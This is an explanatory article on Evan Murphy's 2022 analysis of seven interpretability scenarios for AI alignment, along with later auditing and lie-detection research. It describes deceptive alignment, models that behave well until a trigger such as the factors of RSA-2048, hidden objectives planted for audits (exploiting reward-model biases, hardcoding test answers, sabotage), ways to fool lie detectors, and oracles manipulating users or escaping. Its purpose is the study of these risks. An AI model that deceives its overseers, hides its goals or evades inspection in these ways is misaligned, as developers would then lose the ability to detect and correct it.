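# Evan R. Murphy's seven scenarios in which interpretability helps solve AI alignment

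## What is the post about, and what does it assume?

Interpretability is research that lets people understand what happens inside a machine learning model. Developers create a neural network by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing the rules it follows, and nobody can simply read those numbers to learn why the network gives one answer and not another. AI alignment is the problem of getting such systems to do what people want, even when they become capable enough to cause a catastrophe. On 12 May 2022 Evan R. Murphy published "Interpretability's Alignment-Solving Potential: Analysis of 7 Scenarios" on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where alignment researchers discuss their work. He imagines seven breakthroughs in interpretability and analyses how each would affect alignment. He favours the field because it seems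 to him the best resource available for one central part of the problem, but the most promising breakthroughs would need nearly perfect tools, which researchers had barely begun to build in 2022.

Murphy formally defines a model as interpretable to the extent that people can understand why it made a decision or reliably predict its output, a definition he takes from Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*. He uses "transparency" to mean the same thing as interpretability. Most of the seven scenarios go well beyond this definition, for example by having people read off a model's goal.

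### Karnofsky's question

In February 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, a list of questions whose answers he thought would help people spend money and effort better. One was which "relatively well-scoped research activities" are particularly likely to help with alignment. In an appendix, *detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*, Karnofsky writes that a lot of alignment research fits existing academic and engineering traditions but does not necessarily aim at the hardest parts of the problem. A lot of other work is motivated by deep concern about catastrophe, but even very intelligent outsiders cannot understand its purpose. He wanted research that is relevant to the hardest and most important parts of the problem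 and that newcomers can take up without adopting an unusual worldview. He thought a "vanishingly small percentage" of the field qualified, but noted that other people put the share much higher.

Karnofsky argues that if someone could clearly identify a line of research like this, funders could build fellowships, conferences, grants and prizes around it, and the big AI labs would have well-defined work to hire people for. He knew of fewer than ten people who were comparing alignment agendas in this way, even part-time.

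Murphy calls such work "High-leverage Alignment Research" and argues that interpretability qualifies. In this post he tests only the first of Karnofsky's two criteria, relevance to the hardest parts of the problem. The project began as his final assignment for AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course on AI safety, and grew into a couple of months of work. He announced the series in *New series of posts answering one of Holden's "Important, actionable research questions"*, where he promised at least one more post after the introduction and the scenarios. He planned to address the second criterion, ease of entry, in that later work, but it does not seem to have appeared. In May 2026 the page for the series, *Interpretability Research for the Most Important Century*, still listed only the original two posts.

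### Four parts of alignment

Murphy needed a list of the parts of the alignment problem before he could say which were hardest. He spent a few days on one and came up with outer alignment, inner alignment and "alignment tax", the extra cost of making a system safe. Then he reread a 2020 paper by Evan Hubinger, at the time a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and preferred its list. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* splits alignment tax in two, which makes four parts. Murphy is somewhat reassured that he and Hubinger arrived at nearly the same list, though he admits he may have been half remembering an earlier reading of the paper.

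Outer alignment is about whether we would like a model that fully pursued its training objective. Suppose a company trains an AI maths tutor by rewarding whatever raises pupils' test scores. A tutor that cared only about test scores might drill children on the exam format and neglect understanding, or leak them the answers. In that case the company chose a bad objective, and training the tutor to pursue it better will not help.

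Inner alignment is about whether the trained model pursues that objective. Suppose that during training, the pupils who spend longest with the tutor also score highest. The company may then get a tutor that pursues time on the app instead. As long as time and scores go together, nobody watching from outside can tell the difference.

The other two parts are training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether a developer with a lead could use the training method without losing that lead. If an expert teacher has to check every reply the tutor gives in training, a rival who skips the checks may well ship first. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. A tutor that is safe because it only recites multiplication tables doesn't meet this standard, and schools will buy something else. Hubinger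 includes these two parts because a safe but unusable system changes very little and leaves everyone else's AI as dangerous as before.

Inner alignment can fail in several ways, and three terms come up in nearly every scenario. A *mesa-optimizer* is a trained model that searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the training objective. The tutor would be one if it compared possible lessons by how long each would keep a child on the app, rather than only following habits it had learned.

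*Deceptive alignment* means that a model with a goal other than the intended one behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. Suppose the tutor has also learned from its training data that the company retrains tutors whose pupils do badly. It can then get the most time on the app in the long run by raising test scores until the company releases it, and pursuing time on the app afterwards. The company would see good results in testing in this case too, so they are poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

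In *suboptimality alignment*, a model behaves well only because of an error or gap in its knowledge, and may stop once that is corrected. The tutor might teach properly because it wrongly predicts that good marks are the best way to keep pupils coming back, then switch to games when it learns that they work better. Someone who could read its goal would at least catch this problem before release. Murphy is more troubled by a model that holds the right goal only because of a mistake, since an inspector would find the right goal and the model could still abandon it after learning more.

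### The proposals that need better tools

Interpretability does not produce a safe AI system by itself. Murphy says that people must always pair it with some other proposal for building one, and he used to think this made it secondary. He changed his mind after noticing how many proposals were stuck on something that interpretability could supply. These are the ones that the scenarios would mainly rescue:

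- *Imitative amplification*. A person answers questions with a model's help, developers train the model to imitate the answers of the pair, and the person then works with the improved model, round after round. In the limit this imitates a huge tree of humans consulting one another. Because only humans do the steering in that tree, Murphy considers this the proposal most likely to be outer aligned.
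- *Approval-directed amplification*, which Hubinger calls approval-based. The loop is the same, but developers train the model to give answers that the assisted human approves of. It may come up with ideas no human would have had, and also with bad ideas that sound convincing.
- *Debate*. A model argues against a copy of itself in front of a human judge, in the hope that honest and helpful arguments win most often.
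- *Market making*, a proposal Hubinger published after finishing the list of 11. One model predicts what a human will end up believing about a question, and another looks for the arguments that would shift that prediction most.
- *Recursive reward modeling*. Developers use human feedback to train a model that scores behaviour, train an agent to earn high scores, and then let the agent help people give feedback on its successor.
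- *Microscope AI*. Developers train a model only to predict data, then use interpretability tools to extract what it has learned, and people act on that knowledge themselves. There is no AI agent at all.
- *STEM AI*. Developers train a model purely on science, engineering and mathematics, and use interpretability tools to make sure that it is not reasoning about anything else, above all about people.

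Murphy counts all 11 of Hubinger's proposals as depending on transparency tools. Three have the tools in their names. Five use *relaxed adversarial training*, in which developers search for cases where a model would misbehave and train against them. These cases can be descriptions of situations or internal states of the model, as well as concrete inputs. Hubinger argued in 2019 that this is unlikely to work unless someone can look inside the model. The details of the other three proposals show that they need the tools too. These are microscope AI, STEM AI and a version of imitative amplification in which a human, helped by an earlier copy of the model, inspects the new one at intervals.

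The count is correct, but it supports only modest conclusions because of how Hubinger assembled the list. Earlier writing had mostly dealt with outer alignment, so Hubinger deliberately gave each of the 11 proposals an inner alignment component, and warned that proponents might not recognise the results as their own. For example, the DeepMind researchers who proposed recursive reward modeling made human feedback on the agent's internal reasoning optional, and noted that it might be difficult if the agent was hard to interpret. Hubinger made such oversight a core part of the proposal. So the 11 out of 11 is mostly evidence that a researcher who had thought hard about inner alignment knew of no good way to get it without looking inside the model. That still seems significant for sceptics of the field, though it is weaker evidence than 11 independent judgments would be.

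The timing of an inspection matters as much as the ability to do one. The simplest plan is to inspect a finished model and discard it if something is wrong. Hubinger thinks this could catch an ordinary mistaken goal, but probably not a deceptive model that is actively trying to fool the inspection. Relaxed adversarial training checks the model during training instead, which can push it away from deception before any develops. The risk is that the model learns to pass the check without meeting the condition the check is meant to test, making the model harder to interpret than before.

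Murphy bases his choice of inner alignment as the hardest part on the same list of 11 proposals. Some look aligned but may not be competitive, such as microscope AI. Others look competitive but not aligned, such as rewarding an agent for reaching a hand-written goal with no tools to check what it learned. He settles on inner alignment because developers could not have inner aligned any of the 11 with real confidence using 2022 technology. His choice is tentative, made only if he has to pick one part, and he finds it about as important that hardly any proposal does well on all four parts at once.

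### Best cases and generous assumptions

Murphy took his method from Karnofsky, who suggested imagining the "best case" for each line of alignment research and asking how confident one would feel deploying an advanced AI whose safety rested mainly on that line. This is meant to show which lines would be most valuable if they went well, and which kinds of failure none of them addresses. Karnofsky's next step was to work backward to intermediate results and estimate their probabilities. Murphy left that step for a possible later post.

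Other people had already listed uses for interpretability. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher then at the AI company Anthropic, listed about 20 in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, from checking a model for deception before release to helping regulators write better rules. Nanda wrote the list in one to three hours and gives most entries a sentence or two. In April 2022 the alignment researcher Beth Barnes published a shorter list focused on technical alignment, which overlaps with some of Murphy's scenarios. Murphy covers fewer uses than Nanda and mostly leaves out changes in norms and culture, but considers how each scenario would affect all four parts of alignment.

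Nanda later argued for keeping many uses in mind rather than "carefully back-chaining from a specific and fragile theory of ...". Each of Murphy's scenarios is a fairly specific chain, though having seven reduces the dependence on any one. A small discussion group that Nanda ran also disagreed about when to use interpretability tools. Nanda expected them to work for auditing a trained model but to fail if developers trained against them, since a model ordinarily gets no feedback on how its internals look. Others expected the reverse, because a sophisticated deceptive model might learn to evade an audit, while tools used during training could steer the process away from deceptive models before a sophisticated one arises. Murphy's scenarios include both uses, so this disagreement affects the value of several of them.

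He makes some large assumptions throughout:

- Interpretability gets plenty of money and talented people.
- Advanced AI comes from scaled-up versions of systems not vastly different from the deep learning of 2022. If it comes from something else, Murphy concedes, studying today's networks could be worth much less.
- The tools mostly work perfectly. He leaves open whether a good but imperfect lie detector, say, or a combination of several partial successes would be enough.
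- Coordination between developers or governments, and the misuse of AI that does what its owners want, stay mostly outside the analysis.

These assumptions are reasonable for a best-case exercise, but they make every benefit in the post conditional. Murphy asks what a tool would be good for if researchers had it.

The list of scenarios also uses the term *myopia*, which means optimizing only for the present training step (per-step myopia) or the present training episode, a longer run of steps (per-episode myopia). Deceptive alignment requires a model to give something up now for a later payoff, so if developers could verify that a model is myopic, they could largely rule out deception without having to find it directly.

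Murphy orders the scenarios roughly from the most ambitious to the most attainable, and says that in many cases it is hard to tell which of two would be harder to reach:

1. People can fully understand any neural network in a reasonably short time.
2. People can reliably detect whether a model is a mesa-optimizer, and read off precisely what its goal is.
3. People can tell, every time, whether an AI is lying in natural language.
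4. People can reliably verify that a model is myopic.
5. People can locate a model's beliefs about what it has observed, which would make relaxed adversarial training effective.
6. People can reliably detect whether a model contains a model of human beings.
7. People can identify what a model believes about the difference between training and deployment, its use in the real world.

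## What could be done with tools that read a model's whole workings, goals or lies?

Each of Murphy's first three scenarios would let people catch a model with the wrong goal before releasing it. The scenarios also overlap. Murphy thinks the best form of goal reading would also provide a lie detector, and that a perfect lie detector might let people learn a model's goal by asking it.

### Full understanding of any network

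In Scenario 1, anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the best tools can work out everything the model does in a reasonably short time. Murphy calls this the holy grail of the field and invites impatient sceptics to skip ahead. Since "understand" could mean almost anything, he borrows three tests from Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, who offered them in a 2021 Open Philanthropy call for research proposals:

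- *A theory of every neuron.* Neurons are a network's small computing units, and they sit in layers that feed one another. The researcher states what each neuron detects, then checks the claims layer by layer. If the account of one layer is right, do the weights really produce the next layer as described? Olah likens this to a proof by induction.
- *A theory of every parameter.* Here the researcher explains why each weight has the value it has. In one image classifier, a wheel detector feeds a car detector. The weights between them must be positive at the bottom of the image and nowhere else, because cars have wheels at the bottom. Ideally the theory would also predict weights that nobody has looked at yet.
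- *Rebuilding by hand.* Working only from the theory, the researcher writes the weights for a network that does the same thing, without consulting the original.

Olah points out that the neuron-by-neuron check could also verify some safety claims. Rebuilding a network by hand looks like the hardest test to pass by accident, because people can convince themselves of a plausible explanation for a neuron, but they can run a handwritten network to see whether it works.

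With this ability, inspectors could look directly for deceptive alignment or any other mistaken goal, and for at least some suboptimality alignment. Of these three scenarios, this is the only one where Murphy lists microscope AI as a proposal that would become workable, which makes sense because microscope AI needs people to extract everything a model has learned. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, an account of Olah's thinking written by someone else, compares this to having all the linguistic knowledge inside Google Translate and not just its translations. Developers could also catch bad models early and save training time, though the tools might need a lot of computing power.

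Murphy bases his hope mainly on automation and on circuits that recur across models. A circuit is a group of neurons that together do one job. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that once people understand small circuits well, machines could do most of the remaining work. If different networks also learn the same circuits, researchers could build a library of them instead of starting again with each model. Olah's team found one such pattern in many image classifiers, which detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combine the results.

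Olah pictures the result as something like readable computer code, perhaps as long as the whole Linux kernel. He also expects networks to become easier to read as they approach human ability, and then to rely increasingly on concepts that are crisp but alien. If he is right, the systems that alignment researchers worry about most would be harder to understand fully. Murphy adds that a single set of tools may not work across very different kinds of network.

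Neither hope has been fulfilled yet. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026), a survey of the field, still lists automation and the transfer of circuits between models as directions for future research. A main obstacle is superposition, in which networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

The effect is plain even in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) analyzes one block of 3,072 neurons near the model's output. He can name 27 neurons that together control when the block adjusts the next word. The knowledge they route is still tangled up across roughly 3,040 others. By Olah's neuron test, the 27 named neurons are under 1% of those in this one block.

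The interpretability company Goodfire has tried to take apart the weights directly, which is closer to Olah's test for parameters. It split a language model's 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 pieces, many of which become active in recognisable contexts. Knowing when a piece is active doesn't explain why its weights have their values, and Goodfire presents the pieces as a basis for further analysis. Some researchers have lowered their aims. According to *Field Guide*, an online overview of the subject, Google DeepMind's team has moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to "pragmatic interpretability", which means using imperfect understanding to solve particular safety problems.

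### Reading off a goal

In Scenario 2, which requires less, people can tell whether a model is a mesa-optimizer and read precisely what its goal is, even if much of the network remains obscure. Murphy separates a weak version from a strong one using a distinction from Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization*, between agents with goals and systems that reliably move towards certain end states without being agents, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley.

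In the weak version, the tools show whether a model is a goal-directed agent and, if so, its terminal goal, meaning the goal it pursues for its own sake. This is already enough to reject a maths tutor whose secret goal is to keep students on the app. If the model isn't an agent, however, the tools can't show what else it is.

The strong version covers those other models too. People can learn which end states a model tends towards if it optimizes without being an agent, or what its rules are if it runs on rules of thumb. They can also read an agent's instrumental goals, which it pursues only as steps towards something else. The tutor's would include raising test scores until the company releases it.

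The weak version is valuable mainly if advanced AI systems turn out to be agents with a goal located in a specific part of the network. Murphy cites arguments that the most competitive systems will be mesa-optimizers, and a 2020 paper in which Daniel Filan and colleagues found that neural networks are surprisingly modular. He infers that powerful models may have concentrated "goal centers". This inference is somewhat weak, because a network can have modules without its goal being located in one of them. Murphy also knew of no substantial research on how to recognise a mesa-optimizer by examining its internals.

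Hubinger had sketched a way to make goals easier to find. Developers would design a model with separate parts for its picture of the world, its search procedure and its objective. They would inspect each part to make sure nothing had leaked into it from the others, and train the model to stay as readable as possible. An overseer would then have to approve the objective, but would only need to check that the other parts didn't favour one set of values over another. The plan depends on a conjecture that the most competitive models are highly coherent optimizers, which would split cleanly into these parts.

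Developers who could read a model's goal perfectly would know when it was wrong, but they would still need a way to train a model with the right one. Without that, they would have to keep training models and discarding them until one had the right goal. They would never finish if their training method never produced it. If one run in fifty did, they would train fifty models on average, while a rival who skipped the check would train only one.

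Murphy recognises this retraining loop as a serious threat to training competitiveness. Starting the checks early in training, which he wants anyway in case models learn to hide their goals, might help because less training is lost when a model fails. Developers would also see which wrong goal a model had learned, which could help them work out what to change. They could shortcut the loop by training the model against the check itself, but this is safe only if the check is perfect.

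### Audits for planted goals

Auditing games are the closest experiments to Scenario 2. In an early version at OpenAI, one researcher secretly altered a network, for example so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another had to find the change using only interpretability tools.

Researchers have since planted hidden objectives in language models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective in a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier successes at this task relied on access to the model's training data, which contained evidence of the objective. Those successes therefore did not come from reading the model's workings alone.

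They gave the same task to an AI auditor to test whether it could do it without that data. The target was a version of the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training included fake documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models (the systems that score a model's answers during training), such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these biases and conceal this. To succeed, the auditor had to show that the target knew it was exploiting known errors in reward models.

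The auditor could question the target and use a new tool made from two copies of it. One copy turns a snapshot of the target's internal activity into a text description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the text alone. The two copies are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate, so the description has to carry information about the activity. In a typical success, the auditor got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions that labelled this as a known reward-model bias.

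Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors using its tool without training data found a model's motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for auditors without the tool. That is real progress on reading a motive from a model's internals, but the auditor still usually missed it. The result also depended on which layer of the network the tool was trained on. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a later layer, the tool's descriptions often mentioned particular biases but never the motive behind them. Some descriptions also contain invented details, so the researchers look for repeated themes and check them by other methods.

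Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much broader test, with less encouraging results for interpretability. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses per attempt. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write many varied openings for the target model to continue, which did not involve looking inside the target.

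Tools that read or altered the models' internal activity raised the investigator's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models with the stronger training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone, partly because it made poor use of the evidence. For example, when a model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the test answers, one tool pointed to features about competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic coding questions. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools.

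Anthropic has also tested the audits it runs before releasing its models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a human working with an AI auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage, so this task was much easier than finding a deceptive model.

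All these exercises fall short of Scenario 2. None of them tested whether a model was a mesa-optimizer. The researchers also knew what they had planted, so they could tell when an auditor missed it. When an auditor finds nothing in an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether it missed something, and developers would need to be able to trust that result before releasing a powerful system.

### A lie detector that never errs

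In Scenario 3, people can always tell whether an AI is lying in natural language. Murphy imagines that researchers find a "neural tell", a pattern of internal activity that is always present when a model lies. For example, an honest answer might mainly use the parts of the network that store facts about the world, while a lie might also use parts involved in hypothetical situations or fiction. He hopes only that some reliable pattern exists, and doesn't expect it to work exactly like this example.

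If developers could then train a model that always passed the lie detector, they could ask about its goals and believe the answers. If the model couldn't describe its goals, they could ask it to predict what it would do in various situations. The model might still make mistakes or refuse to answer, so a lie detector doesn't directly solve eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

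Murphy thinks it could do so indirectly, and his example is a debate on the question "What is First Debater's terminal goal?" The opponent is a copy of the same model, and both know that they are under lie detection. He considers three outcomes:

- *The debater answers.* It says that its goal is to win the present debate. The copy can't dispute this without lying, so it concedes. The judge learns that the model is myopic.
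- *The copy exposes it.* The debater declines to answer. The copy knows the goal because it shares it, and says that the goal is to win as many debates as possible. The detector shows no lie and the copy wins. The judge learns that the model is not myopic, and also what it wants.
- *Both refuse.* The debate ends in a stalemate, and the judge learns only that the model has some goal beyond this debate.

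A myopic debater cares only about winning the current debate, so it gains nothing by refusing to answer. A debater with longer-term plans might refuse and accept a stalemate if answering could lead developers to retrain it. Murphy therefore concludes that a lie detector is also a test for myopia, and myopia would largely rule out deceptive alignment.

Murphy thinks a myopic model will always have a reason to answer honestly. People could then learn whatever it knows, which would solve ELK and deliver the strong version of Scenario 2. If the model isn't myopic, the result depends on what its copy reveals. A copy that always revealed the model's goal would deliver the weak version of Scenario 2, and one that revealed the answer to any question would solve ELK as well. If both debaters refuse, people get neither. Murphy says a long-term planner with unknown goals would make him "very nervous",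 and he would probably keep retraining it until he got a myopic model or one that talked.

### Does the inference hold?

Murphy notes that the refusals make sense only if the debaters know about the detector. Otherwise one might tell the truth while the other lies, as in an ordinary debate. He thinks it would be hard to keep the detector secret from them, and impossible if they were supposed to use it on each other. This condition seems fairly harmless, since the detector would still catch a debater that didn't know about it and lied.

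Whether models have coherent beliefs matters more. Murphy gives the example of GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could contradict itself because it predicted text rather than reporting one consistent view of the world. He suspects that advanced models will be more coherent, but he worries that training for honesty could produce a model that says one thing and does another because its actions don't depend on the beliefs it talks about. Such a model could give a sincere answer that passed the detector but told people little about what it would do.

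Joe Collman, who commented on a draft of the post, also objected that an advanced AI may have no clear goal to report. Its honest answer might be a complex mess of heuristics that happens to correlate with winning, or an explanation that the question is confused and that it has no single terminal goal. Murphy replies that people could search the mess for the meaning they care about and ask follow-up questions if the original question was confused. He thinks the main ideas of the example still hold.

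This reply seems too quick, because the debate is supposed to separate models whose goal ends with the present debate from those with a longer-term goal, and a model driven by a collection of habits may fit neither group. Some habits might help it win now, while others make it agreeable to judges it will meet again. A myopic model that didn't understand its own motives might also have no answer to give, so silence would no longer be good evidence of a long-term goal.

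A model could also get past a tool that detects lies by saying something true but misleading. For example, a debater that wants to win as many debates as possible can truthfully say that it is trying to win this one. A careful judge would ask whether it wants anything else. Murphy accepts that people would need to question such models from many angles and check every word for double meanings, and he expects they could automate most of this. The copy could help by pointing out what the debater omitted, but only if it was willing to do so.

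The claim about ELK is shakier than the one about myopia, because it depends on the judge as well as the detector. A myopic debater reveals what it knows when that helps it win. If the judge can't see why a fact matters, or prefers a simpler answer, both debaters can leave the fact out without lying.

The detector also covers only what a model says, so it helps most with systems that answer questions. Hubinger has argued that such systems could be enough if people mainly want advanced AI to help with work like running companies or doing research, rather than to control robots. Adding lie detection and questions about goals would also make training more expensive.

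### Probes for deception

Murphy suggests looking for a neural tell by training weak models in settings that reward them for lying to one another, and comparing them with models that cooperate on similar tasks. He thinks it would be too dangerous to teach highly capable models to lie, so researchers would have to hope that a tell found in weak models also appears in strong ones, which he calls a major assumption.

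Much of the current work uses probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. *Rift* (2026) reports an apparent sign of lying in the internal activity of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers collected honest and lying answers about 12 facts in each of three subjects, geography, science and history. A probe trained only on geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers in science and history. However, the lies shared a template, and the researchers acknowledge that the probe may have learned to recognise the template rather than deception.

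Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested whether one probe could detect different kinds of deception. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random lie higher than a random honest answer, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Their best single probe improved AUC by only 0.032, while choosing a suitable probe for each kind of deception, with hindsight, improved it by 0.108. This counts against a single neural signal for all deception. They advise developers to decide which kinds they are worried about and use matching probes, which is sensible for known risks but helps less with a kind of lie that nobody has thought of.

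Probes can also learn to detect the wrong thing. If researchers train a probe only on cases where a model is supposed to tell the truth, the true answer is always the expected answer, so they can't tell from the training examples which of the two the probe has learned to detect. If the model is later supposed to give false answers, a probe for the expected answer will label false answers as true and true answers as false. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) offers this as an explanation for some very poor results, including an average AUC of 0.376, worse than guessing, across four models after further training.

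The same paper has an encouraging result for Scenario 3. Probes trained on a mixture of truthful and deceptive cases reached a perfect AUC of 1.000, even on a model that answered falsely in every test of this kind. So the truth was still readable inside the model while it gave false answers. But the researchers had set up the task and knew the right answers, and they needed examples of deception to train the probes. When a model lies about its own goal, nobody knows the right answer in advance.

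## What could be done with tools that read only particular beliefs or habits of thought?

Scenarios 4 to 7 require less than full understanding of a network. In each, people can read one particular thing inside a model, such as how far ahead it plans. Scenarios 4, 5 and 7 mainly address deceptive alignment, while Scenario 6 is mostly about manipulation.

### How far ahead a model plans

In Scenario 4, people can reliably verify that a model is myopic. This would largely rule out deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well now to gain something later. For example, an AI maths tutor that cares only about the present lesson has no reason to do this.

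Hubinger calls this kind of test "precursor checking" in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, which he published a month after Murphy's post. The test is meant to catch long-range planning before the model becomes deceptive and tries to evade the tools. It fails if a model can become deceptive without planning far ahead.

Murphy suggests that tools might monitor the time horizon of a model's plans, or find the circuits that determine how much it values later rewards. Hubinger argues that per-step myopia should be much easier to verify than per-episode myopia, because inspectors only have to find out whether the model plans across several steps. A tutor with per-episode myopia may plan a whole lesson, so inspectors would find such planning even in a model that is myopic as intended, and would have to work out whether it extends past the end of the episode.

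The weak version of Scenario 4 therefore covers only per-step myopia, which market making and approval-directed amplification require. Debate, recursive reward modeling and STEM AI require per-episode myopia, so they need the strong version. In debate, for example, a good opening argument anticipates the replies.

Murphy also expects a myopic model to have no reason to gather power, protect itself from changes or hide its workings, so other interpretability tools should work better on it. The checks for myopia would still have to begin early in training, because a model that was already deceptive might develop decoy circuits that look myopic. Myopia also doesn't fix an ordinary wrong goal. For example, a tutoring model that aims to make the current lesson last as long as possible is myopic but still a bad tutor.

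Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, doubts that myopic agents can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. He argues that an agent has to do some thinking about the long term to act competently over long periods, and "we don't know how to stop that cognition from being goal-directed". Murphy is wary of this problem, but thinks approval-directed amplification and market making could be quite competitive anyway. He also thinks most of Ngo's earlier arguments against myopia don't apply here, because they concern myopic training, and developers who could verify how a model thinks would not necessarily have to train it that way.

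The main question seems to be whether a model can reason about the distant future without having goals for it. An approval-directed model might write a sound ten-year plan for a railway only because the person judging it today would approve of the plan. That seems possible in principle, but it makes Scenario 4 harder. Inspectors would find a lot of long-range reasoning in such a model, and would have to work out whether its goal was the railway itself or only today's approval.

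Donald Hobson, who commented on a draft of Murphy's post, came up with a counterexample to the claim that myopic models can't be deceptive. A model that cares only about its reward in the present episode, but believes that time travel is possible, might behave well until its release, then take over the world, build a time machine, and go back to set its reward in that episode to infinity. Murphy notes that the counterexample also works for per-step myopia, and that the model must believe in a kind of time travel with multiple timelines.

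This particular plan is not a serious worry, but it shows that a short-term goal can produce a long-term plan if the model has odd enough beliefs. Hubinger mentions a less exotic problem in a footnote to his tech tree. A model with a short horizon might cooperate with future versions of itself, and so behave like one with a long horizon. According to *Open Problems in Myopia*, an essay he co-wrote, developers would want a myopic model that imitates a human never to imitate badly now to make its later imitation easier.

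### What a model believes it has seen

A deceptive model has to decide when it is safe to stop pretending, and it may wait for evidence that no tester could fake. Hubinger's 2019 essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives an example from Paul Christiano: the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. Nobody knew its two prime factors when Hubinger wrote. Finding the factors of such a number is vastly harder than checking them. Even for a number as small as 2,021, finding the factors 43 and 47 by hand takes much longer than multiplying them.

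Suppose the tutor teaches properly unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. Testers can't expose it by trying inputs, because they would have to factor the number to write the input that triggers the bad behavior. But somebody may publish the factors one day, and if the tutor stays in use for long enough, they will probably appear in its input.

Many triggers are like this. For example, a model trained on web text could wait for a date later than any in its training data. Testers can easily type a false date, but they may find it harder to make the rest of the input convincing. Hubinger also considers triggers for which nobody knows whether a matching input exists.

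In Scenario 5, people can locate a model's beliefs about what it has observed, so they can search those beliefs instead of inputs. If the tutor is waiting for the factors, some part of it must register whether it has seen them. Testers who found that part could examine what the tutor would do if it believed it had seen the factors, even if the testers didn't know the factors themselves. If it would misbehave, developers could train against that. Relaxed adversarial training currently lacks this ability to locate beliefs, which would make it effective.

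In Hubinger's version, an adversary proposes a description of a situation, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer, such as a human working with the model's help, then estimates how likely the situation is to arise in deployment and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if it does. The penalty is the product of the two probabilities, so estimates of 2% and 90% give a penalty of 1.8%.

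Testers have to search over the right beliefs. Beth Barnes, whose summary of the idea Murphy quotes, warns that they may never find what triggers defection if they search too narrowly, for example only over whether the model thinks it is raining. If they search too broadly, they may find cases that look like defection but are harmless. For example, the tutor might abandon maths for games because it believes the school has asked for an afternoon of games.

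Christiano proposed restricting the adversary's descriptions, allowing "an input that contains X" but not a description that simply specifies inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone. Hubinger's penalty makes this restriction less important, because a far-fetched situation gets a low probability and adds little. Joe Collman pointed out that some false alarms are tolerable as long as they don't make the procedure uncompetitive, so a search that is a bit too broad may be fine. This seems right, since a slightly broad search mainly wastes effort, while too narrow a search could lead developers to release a deceptive model.

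Murphy thinks Scenario 5 should prevent deceptive alignment and might solve inner alignment altogether. One reason for optimism is Hubinger's suggestion that a model's picture of the world may be among its easiest parts to extract, because researchers can look for the parts of the network that share the most information with the world. Even after finding that picture, researchers would still have much to do before they could find a single belief about one number.

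Hubinger's most demanding condition is that some capable model be transparent enough for the overseer to become confident in it. The overseer also relies on help from the model it is judging, although developers could use an older copy that they trust instead. Suboptimality alignment is also hard to rule out here, because the overseer has to judge both what the model is waiting for and what goals it would adopt after learning more.

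### Whether a model thinks about people

In Scenario 6, people can reliably detect whether an AI system contains a model of human beings, and developers can train against such modeling. The weak version gives only a yes or no, while the strong version shows details of what the system knows about people.

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant explain why this knowledge might be dangerous. They imagine that an AI designs a transit system for a new city and the people who check the design think it looks good. If the AI knows a lot about people, it may have found a design that appeals to the checkers but works badly. If it knows only about transport, their approval is better evidence that the design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares by studying past tests, whose high score is weaker evidence that they know the subject. They also think that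 a system with accurate models of humans is close to one that manipulates them, so a small bug could turn it into one.

These tools would mainly help STEM AI, whose safety depends on its never reasoning about people. Murphy adds that they might also make a boxed oracle safe. A boxed oracle is a system that only answers questions and runs on an isolated computer. It could manipulate its users, perhaps even through yes-or-no answers. It could also use technical skill to break out, or someone could decide to let it out. Removing its model of humans would deal with the manipulation, but developers would have to solve the other two problems another way.

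A big difficulty is that almost any task contains information about people. As Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge, a transit system is for human passengers, so it is hard even to state the task without describing them. Abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them. Murphy lists this as a reason for pessimism, yet he also thinks the weak version of the scenario "seems quite achievable". He could be right on both counts, but a detector that flags every useful model wouldn't help much. Developers would probably need at least part of the strong version, so that they could accept a model that contains information about when people commute and reject one that contains information about how to flatter a city council.

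Hubinger pointed out in his 2020 list of proposals that STEM AI also can't help with alignment research, because that would require it to think about humans. It might therefore produce technology that makes advanced AI easier to build without making it easier to align.

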